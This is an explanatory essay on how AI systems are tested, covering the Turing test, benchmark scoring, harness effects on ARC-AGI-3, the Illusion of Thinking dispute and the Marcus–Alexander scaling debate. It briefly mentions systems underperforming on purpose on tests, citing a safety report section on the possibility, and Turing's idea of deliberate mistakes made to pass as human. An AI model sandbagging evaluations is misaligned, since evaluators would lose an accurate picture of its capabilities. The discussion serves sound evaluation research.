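# Testing AI systems for intelligence, and what a failed test says about future capability

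## What tests of machine intelligence are and what people conclude from them

A test of machine intelligence is a task, or a set of tasks, that people give an AI system to find out what it can do. Testers have used conversation, chess, science exams, freelance work and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which their designer built to resist AI. Companies use the results to compare systems, and regulators are increasingly interested in them. People also cite the results in an older argument about what machines will ever be able to do, usually by pointing to a failure. A system gets something wrong that most people get right, and someone concludes that systems like it will never get it right. To judge that conclusion, one needs to know how testers arrive at a result and what the failure would prove.

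### The imitation game

The best-known test is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which of them is the man. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is human.

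The game was a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which Turing thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, one would have to find it by an opinion poll, and that was absurd. The game at least has an outcome that one can observe. It leaves out looks, voice and strength, and it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. His specimen questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. (The specimen answer to the sum arrives after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. He expected a machine that played well to make mistakes on purpose.)

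Turing also saw that his imitation game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might similarly lose because it thinks very differently from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. So a machine that failed might still be able to think, even though Turing took a pass as some evidence that it could.

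Turing may never have meant the imitation game as a practical contest. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads it as a thought experiment whose terms Turing chose as concessions to his critics. Turing had been content with chess as a first testbed, but the critics dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. Gonçalves connects their response with what people now call the AI effect, the habit of thinking a task requires intelligence only until a machine succeeds at it.

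Turing spends much of his 1950 paper answering objections, including a mathematical one that rests on Gödel's theorem. The objections closest to modern arguments from failed tests are those he called "arguments from various disabilities". In these, the objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but claims that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

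Turing observed that people usually offered no support for their claims that machines could never do certain things. He suggested that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, good for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. Most English children, he wrote, generalize from a similarly poor sample when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage of the machines they knew. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare.

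Turing's argument about induction is a good reply to someone who thinks machines cannot do X only because no machine seen so far has done it. It does not show that any particular X is possible, because a belief formed for bad reasons can still be true. Someone with a separate reason for thinking X impossible can accept the whole argument.

### A pass, and what it left open

Turing guessed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Their interrogators were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants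 in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

Some models received only background about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.

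| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not in this study |
| GPT-5 with persona | not in this study | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not in this study |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not in this study |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not in this study |

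A win rate of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, and Jones and Bergen count that as a pass. Turing's forecast implies a lower mark of 30%, because he predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that mark overall even without the persona. Results also depended on the judges. LLaMa with its persona won 65% of its games against the Prolific group and 45% against the undergraduates, who could quiz one another about their campus.

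This hardly settled whether machines are intelligent, given what the interrogators asked. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typo. Ignorance was a good sign of a human, since an AI would have known the answer. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which can do vastly more. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

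Jones and Bergen defend the result against the objection that the models passed by using tricks. In the three-party game, a machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it meets, and they doubt that slang alone would achieve that. They also point out that every program needs instructions of some kind. Gonçalves is stricter and holds that Turing excluded machines engineered specifically to pass, which makes the persona an awkward case. This dispute is about whether the models really passed, and even if they did, that would not show how well they reason.

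### How a benchmark produces a score

Most published results now come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart.

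*GPQA*, one of the ready-made tests in the public Inspect Evals library, illustrates the procedure. A program sends the model each question with its four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter in a set format. The program then picks out the letter and awards a point if it matches the answer key. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the test once and answered 142 of 198 questions correctly (71.7%).

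The 71.7% score depends partly on luck. Its standard error, a rough measure of how far the score would move with another set of similar questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.717 × 0.283/198), or about 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in the same exercise, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gap between the two models could well be due to chance.

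The score also needs a comparison. One is blind guessing, which yields 25%. Another is a human baseline, the measured result of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a running table of results, lists 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web. Inspect Evals gives 65% for the experts in one place and 69.7% in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the lower expert figure by a fair margin but barely beat the higher one.

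The harness is the software around the model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It does little on a multiple-choice exam, but when the model has to fix a fault in a large piece of software, the harness also supplies the tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such repairs, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. But the harness does not always matter much. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organize scattered information, no harness shifted the average by as much as one point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27.2 points.

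Models also give different answers from one run to the next, so testers run the same task several times (the AI company Anthropic calls each attempt a trial). Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and small changes to a task. For *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of skill with particle physics software, researchers ran ten model set-ups through the tasks five times. Of the 280 pairings of a set-up with a task, 231 gave the same result every time and the other 49 switched between pass and fail at least once. The average over all tasks hardly changed from run to run. An anecdote about one question that a chatbot got wrong is a single trial of a single task, so it is a less stable measure than an average.

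Testers can get different scores for the same model on the same questions. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while the research group Epoch AI got an average of 55% over sixteen runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but could not tell which ones, because testers often do not publish them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

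Some models have scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, worse than blind guessing, because they failed to put their answers in the required format and got no points for them, as Epoch AI explains. Such scores show a system's performance, meaning what it did in a given test, which can fall short of its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. Elicitation means getting a system to show its best through instructions, tools, time and memory. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona in the Turing test, for example, doubled the rate at which judges took it for human. The testing organisation METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects what a model could do with plausible further improvements in elicitation, because people who use or steal the model may make those improvements.

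GPQA Diamond is now of little use for comparing frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. GPT-6 Astra leads the Artificial Analysis table with 96.3%, other models follow within a point or so, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*). A benchmark is called saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. In the toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, places a system on a general scale of capability to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it only to within 4.

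A high score may also reflect contamination, which occurs when a system's training data contains test tasks or close copies of them. To prevent this, testers usually use held-out items, which they keep from developers and out of training data. NIST has started a testing programme on this principle, according to the trade publication PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

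Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. A test that lacks it can overrate a system or underrate it. ELIZA matched GPT-4o on the Turing test, and Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written because it found the user a better solution than the one the graders had in mind.

### Three claims and a forecast

People use a failed test to support at least three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

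- This system fails now.
- This kind of system cannot do it.
- No machine can do it.

In earlier three-party versions of the Turing test, for example, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time, according to Jones and Bergen. That was good evidence that those models failed, at least as the testers had set them up. But it would have been wrong to conclude that language models cannot pass, since GPT-4.5, also a language model, later did. A conclusion about all machines would have needed an argument that covers machines nobody has built.

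The claim that a kind of system cannot do a task means that it would fail however much its makers scaled it up or improved it. A list of failures is weak support for that. Supporting the claim requires a reason why the failures must continue, and a definition of the kind of system. The definition has to settle, for example, whether a language model with a calculator, or one whose harness keeps notes for it, still counts as a language model. Unless the person making the claim decides this beforehand, any later pass can be credited to some other kind of system, and no evidence could refute the claim.

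Turing acknowledged that someone might propose trying the experiment straight away with the computers of 1950, but he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well". Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing thought she had no evidence that it could, rather than evidence that it could not. With enough storage and speed and a suitable programme, the engine could have mimicked any other digital computer, including one that did originate things. So even a verdict on a single existing machine may reflect what people have tried with it more than what it can do.

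When a system will pass is a separate question. A system that fails now might pass next month or never. If one kind of system cannot pass, another kind still might next year. Only the claim that no machine can pass settles the question, since it implies that none ever will. Knowing that a pass is possible doesn't tell us when it will happen either. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he offered his estimate of fifty years as a conjecture. Digital computers did learn to play the imitation game, about twenty-five years later than he guessed.

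## What a single failure shows about a system's present ability

When an AI system fails a test, the conclusion that it can't currently do the task is an inference, and it can be badly wrong. In September 2026 one model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one piece of software around it and 99.9% with another. Anyone who saw only the lower score would probably have concluded that the model couldn't solve many of the games.

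### Capability and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the way that ability shows on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the idea to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), he argued that comparisons of people with machines should respect this distinction.

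Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference between performance and competence with two students. One does well by cheating, without competence, while the other knows the material but fails because of anxiety. People often follow Firestone in defining competence as internal knowledge, which invites the objection that only humans know things. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define both terms without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

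AI testers more often speak of capability, which means nearly the same thing but assumes suitable conditions rather than ideal ones. Which conditions count as suitable can decide the result, since a model will pass any test if it is given the answers and fail at most tasks if it may write only one word. So a claim that a system can or can't do something is incomplete unless it states what help the system may have.

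Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt that a model's good score reflects competence, but rarely doubt that a bad score reflects a lack of it. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a system that fails a test of some competence always lacks that competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related worry of a double standard that treats a person's grammatical mistakes as slips and a model's as proof of incompetence.

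This complaint seems fair, but people could use it to excuse any failure, since they can always suppose an undiscovered obstacle was to blame. Someone who blames the test should be able to name the obstacle and, ideally, show that the result changes without it. Researchers have done this in quite a few cases.

### Why a capable system might fail

Sometimes a system fails because the test is flawed. Unclear wording can lead it to solve a different problem from the one the graders had in mind. A faulty answer key is harder to detect, because repeating the test won't expose it. If 10 of a benchmark's 200 listed answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 95% and is marked wrong on the same 10 questions every time.

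A system can also fail a test because of the form of answer it requires. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested language models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. In one, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and told it to reply with the number of the better sentence. In the other, they checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test. The first required them to judge the sentences explicitly, an extra demand unrelated to tracking grammar.

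Comparisons between people and models are misleading when only one side gets help. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than the people had seen.

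Lacking a tool may lower a model's test score more than a person's. Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match average human performance on letter puzzles, which involve spotting how a string such as ABC changes and making the same change to another string. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run a program. This explanation is plausible, but keeping track of an unfamiliar order is arguably part of what the puzzle tests.

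Systems may also need more time to compute. One experimental model refines its internal state over repeated steps before it produces a word. It was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few steps, but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. Testers who allowed only a few steps would have recorded a failure of common sense.

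Even with enough time, a model can fail because one process inside it interferes with another. Small networks that learn a form of addition may acquire a general method and still get new sums wrong for a while, because answers they memorized earlier in training disrupt it. A system can also fail by chance. If it succeeds on one attempt in five, it will fail a single trial 80% of the time. A system may also underperform on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, has a separate section on this possibility.

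Elicitation mostly means removing these obstacles, and outsiders often need the developer's help to do it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Most people who post a chatbot's mistake online have done no elicitation.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without wasting moves. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, at first used only a bare interface, with no further harness, for its official scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that future systems with general intelligence "will not need task-specific external handholding". This is a sensible reason to exclude tricks written for these games, but the bare interface also excluded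 something more ordinary.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its researchers read through the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

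OpenAI's researchers reran the public games with Sol's reasoning kept and with compaction, a setting that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the test, but it identified a specific cause, and removing that cause raised the score substantially. The new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the same games, so the harness accounted for only part of Sol's low score.

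ARC Prize then compared two setups for running OpenAI's next model on unpublished games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to shorten the context.

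| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
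| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, and they came from different effort levels. At any single level, the gap is at least 35 points. Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and every adapter run cost less than the Standard run at the same level. The small differences among the adapter scores probably mean nothing, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

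ARC Prize reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter result seems clearly better as a measure of what Astra can do. The adapter contains no information about the games, and the people who set the human baseline could also remember their thinking from one move to the next.

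Comparisons between models should separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

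A harness can raise a model's score without revealing an ability the model already had. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its games, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and send valid moves, so an inability to do either can't explain the original zero. But the harness also supplied a strategy, so some of the improvement came from the people who wrote it.

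The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This is a good working rule, although the boundary between a model and its harness can move. For example, outside researchers first had GPT-3 write out its reasoning step by step, and OpenAI later built this into its models.

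### The Illusion of Thinking

A year earlier, researchers at Apple had set off a longer argument about what a failure means. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
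- **Checker jumping.** Swap two rows of checkers that face each other across a single empty space.
- **River crossing.** Ferry pairs of actors and agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks world.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. The researchers generally gave each model 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. One illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

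Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Past a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. As they approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, though they were well short of their output limit. When the researchers supplied the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or for checker jumping, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

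*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, was a short comment largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. Its first objection was about the length of the answers. To move *n* discs, one must move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves required, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move, M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

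Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. A 12-disc solution, at about 41,000 tokens, would fit if the model wrote little else. A 15-disc solution to the puzzle would need more than 300,000, so no model could write it out in full, however skilled. When Lawsen had models write a short program that prints the 15-disc solution instead, they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for a firm result.

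Lawsen's second objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, so a model that correctly identified these puzzles as impossible would still have scored zero. The third was that the blocks-world instructions called for the shortest solution, while the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest can be much harder, and the models were given no indication that a longer one would pass.

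The Apple researchers answered their critics in a revised version. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 discs and the river crossings with six or more pairs, and argued that neither change affected the main finding. They seem to be right about output length, because the collapse began at seven or eight discs, far below the limit. Lawsen concedes that it came early but argues that the models chose to stop, and some did write that they would cut the list short. But with eight discs the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, whereas stopping early would only have left a correct list unfinished.

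An early mistake doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't follow the method. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a slip. Its chance of a perfect solution is then 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five discs, 8% for eight and practically nothing for ten. Half of all attempts will have gone wrong by about move 69. The score collapses even though the model is equally accurate at each step. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice was to blame by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely next token, but the score still collapsed. This rules out one source of slips, but a model without any randomness can still have a small error rate.

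The river crossing failures are harder to attribute to accumulated errors. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve it about 90% of the time. Most of the models failed at that size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move by about its fourth move. The researchers suspect that the models had seen few examples with more pairs in training because such examples are rare on the web.

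The Apple researchers refused to count programs like the one Lawsen's models wrote, on the grounds that the method is famous and was probably in the training data. They compared this to a student wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. A teacher can fairly refuse, and writing the program is a different task from making 32,767 moves without a slip, but such an exam shows only whether the student can integrate by hand. The experiments are decent evidence that these models could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, especially since the researchers compared the models with one another and did not test whether people would do better.

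### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that a system fails a task 20 times out of 20. It is tempting to put its success rate at zero. But if the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. So at 95% confidence, 20 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The same formula gives other cases:

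| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure rules out almost nothing except near-perfect reliability. If a system fails every one of more than about 20 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

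A system that succeeds on 14% of attempts can be useful when a correct answer is easy to recognize, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. A user can let the system try ten times and keep an attempt that works, and at least one of the ten will succeed about 78% of the time. The same system is useless for a task where a single mistake is disastrous.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which isn't always true. A model that always picks the most likely next token will give nearly the same answer every time, so 20 runs amount to one attempt. DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi when Shojaee and colleagues ran it this way. With some randomness allowed, it solved the puzzle in 18.2% of attempts.

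The calculation also applies only to the set-up tested. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero on that ARC-AGI-3 game a thousand times in the bare interface, the formula would have put its success rate below 0.3%, yet it scored 97.1% with the Duke harness. More attempts give a more precise estimate of performance under the test's conditions, but finding out whether those conditions held the system back requires better elicitation.

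### When failure is good evidence

A failure counts more heavily against a system the less likely a capable system is to fail the same test. If a system without the ability is sure to fail and a capable one fails with probability *q*, then by Bayes' theorem a failure multiplies the odds that the system lacks the ability by 1/*q*. The odds double if half of all capable systems would fail because the instructions are confusing, and rise fifty-fold if only 2% would.

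Nobody knows *q* exactly, but testers can reduce it a lot. They can give the system the tools, memory and time that its developer recommends, and ask the developer what they have missed. They can repeat the test enough times that bad luck is unlikely to explain a failure. They can also check that every item has a correct answer, that the answer key contains it and that a complete answer fits within the output limit. The Apple team's original river-crossing puzzles would have failed such a check.

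Testers should also find out why the system failed, but they often skip this because it means reading long transcripts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts, and the reasoning behind them, after the two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to look at Sol's attempts, where it found the discarded reasoning. Transcripts can mislead, since what a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour, so it helps to change the suspected cause and rerun the test. Millière and Rathkopf would go further and look inside the model, which they consider the most direct way to tell whether something other than a lack of competence caused a failure.

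The river crossing with three pairs comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The puzzle has a short solution, and the researchers tried it repeatedly. They also published some of the model's reasoning, which points to a cause. In an even easier version with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent both actors across the river, left both agents behind, and then wrongly concluded that it had broken a rule. It was apparently losing track of the rule about who may be left with whom. This is good evidence that the model could not reliably solve these puzzles in writing without tools. It might have done better with a program to check each move, but the researchers chose not to test that.

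## The argument that a test failed today will be passed within years

Suppose the testers have done everything right, and a system really can't do some task at present. Many people who follow AI would still bet on a later system doing it within a few years, because they have watched this happen before. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems have failed many specific tests in the past.
2. Successors of broadly the same kind soon passed most of those tests.
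3. Today's failure resembles the earlier ones.
4. So a successor will probably pass today's test within years, and the failure is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

The reasoning is inductive, like that of the people Turing criticized for judging all machines by the few they had seen. This argument generalizes from how machines have changed rather than from what they could do, which seems a better basis, but the sample can still mislead. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The blogger Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, argued publicly and at length about the second and third.

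### Rerunning the failed prompts

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-2 was an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that enormous amounts of data and computing power had produced only superficial knowledge, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. After GPT-3 came out, he and his collaborator Ernest Davis published a new set of failures. In one, the prompt described someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

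Scott Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), gave many of the same prompts to a later version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for a story about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The newer model wrote that this was improper but that the lawyer might be able to persuade the court.

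Alexander described a cycle. A critic finds trivial tasks that a new system fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger system of the same kind then does them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones. Alexander wrote that the next GPT model got each of Marcus's examples right within a year or two, which slightly overstates the improvement in his own scores.

The prompts may have caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 completed a sentence about a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, by saying that they speak fluent Spanish, not English. But Americans rarely tell one another that they speak English, so Spanish is a sensible guess about how such a sentence would continue. When Alexander rewrote the prompt to be about the person's first language, GPT-3 answered English.

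Alexander's method had a flaw, though, which Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), crediting the point to Davis. Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new failures. If a model's answers vary from run to run, this method can make it look as if there has been progress when there hasn't. For example, a model that gets each of 100 prompts right half the time will fail about 50 of them at the first attempt. If the same model then tries those 50 again, it will pass about 25.

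When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions on the newer version, it gave fewer outlandish answers and corrected some mistakes, but it also got some questions wrong that GPT-3 had got right. The overall gain was much smaller than one would expect from the score of 4.5 out of six. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but was unsure whether the newer version was a real improvement on GPT-3. The reruns therefore support the second premise for the larger step, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but are poor evidence about the smaller step from GPT-3 to the newer version.

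### Whether the successors are the same kind of system

The second premise requires successors "of broadly the same kind". If a later system passes only because its makers added something new, that doesn't show that the original approach could have succeeded.

Alexander addressed this question in his next post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible because nobody knows how to make the comparison. If it is roughly right, Marcus was drawing conclusions about brain-sized networks from two that were 100,000 and 1,000 times smaller, and the larger one had done noticeably better. Alexander also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that five-year-olds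 reason badly but aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have.

The child illustrates the argument well, but we already know that children grow into adults, and nobody knew in 2022 what GPT-3's successors would be able to do. Alexander himself said he was close to 50–50 on whether scale alone could produce the ability to model the world, and that Marcus seemed too sure it couldn't.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus denied having claimed any proof. He argued that developers had given scaling an unusually expensive trial, so the failures were "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should look at alternatives. He cited BIG-bench, a study with 442 authors, which found that larger models improved on many tasks but not on others. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations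 on symbols as in ordinary computer programs, at 80%. Alexander's forecasts implied about 60% for a paradigm shift and 34% for symbol manipulation.

Marcus and Alexander still needed a rule for recognizing a paradigm shift. Marcus proposed that it should count as one if the language model is only one component of a larger system that also includes something like a readable and writable memory for symbolic statements. This rule doesn't clearly settle some cases, such as the models that had to run a program to do well on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. Marcus could reasonably call these hybrids, and someone on Alexander's side could call them language models using a tool. The label hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether AI will be able to do the task.

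### The image bet

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, or combining parts as a description specifies. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, it would produce the right shapes and colors but combine them in more or less any way. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. Vitor, one of his commenters, thought they arose because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them was "AI-complete", or as hard as building general intelligence.

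They bet $100 on five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

On 1 June 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image model available and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

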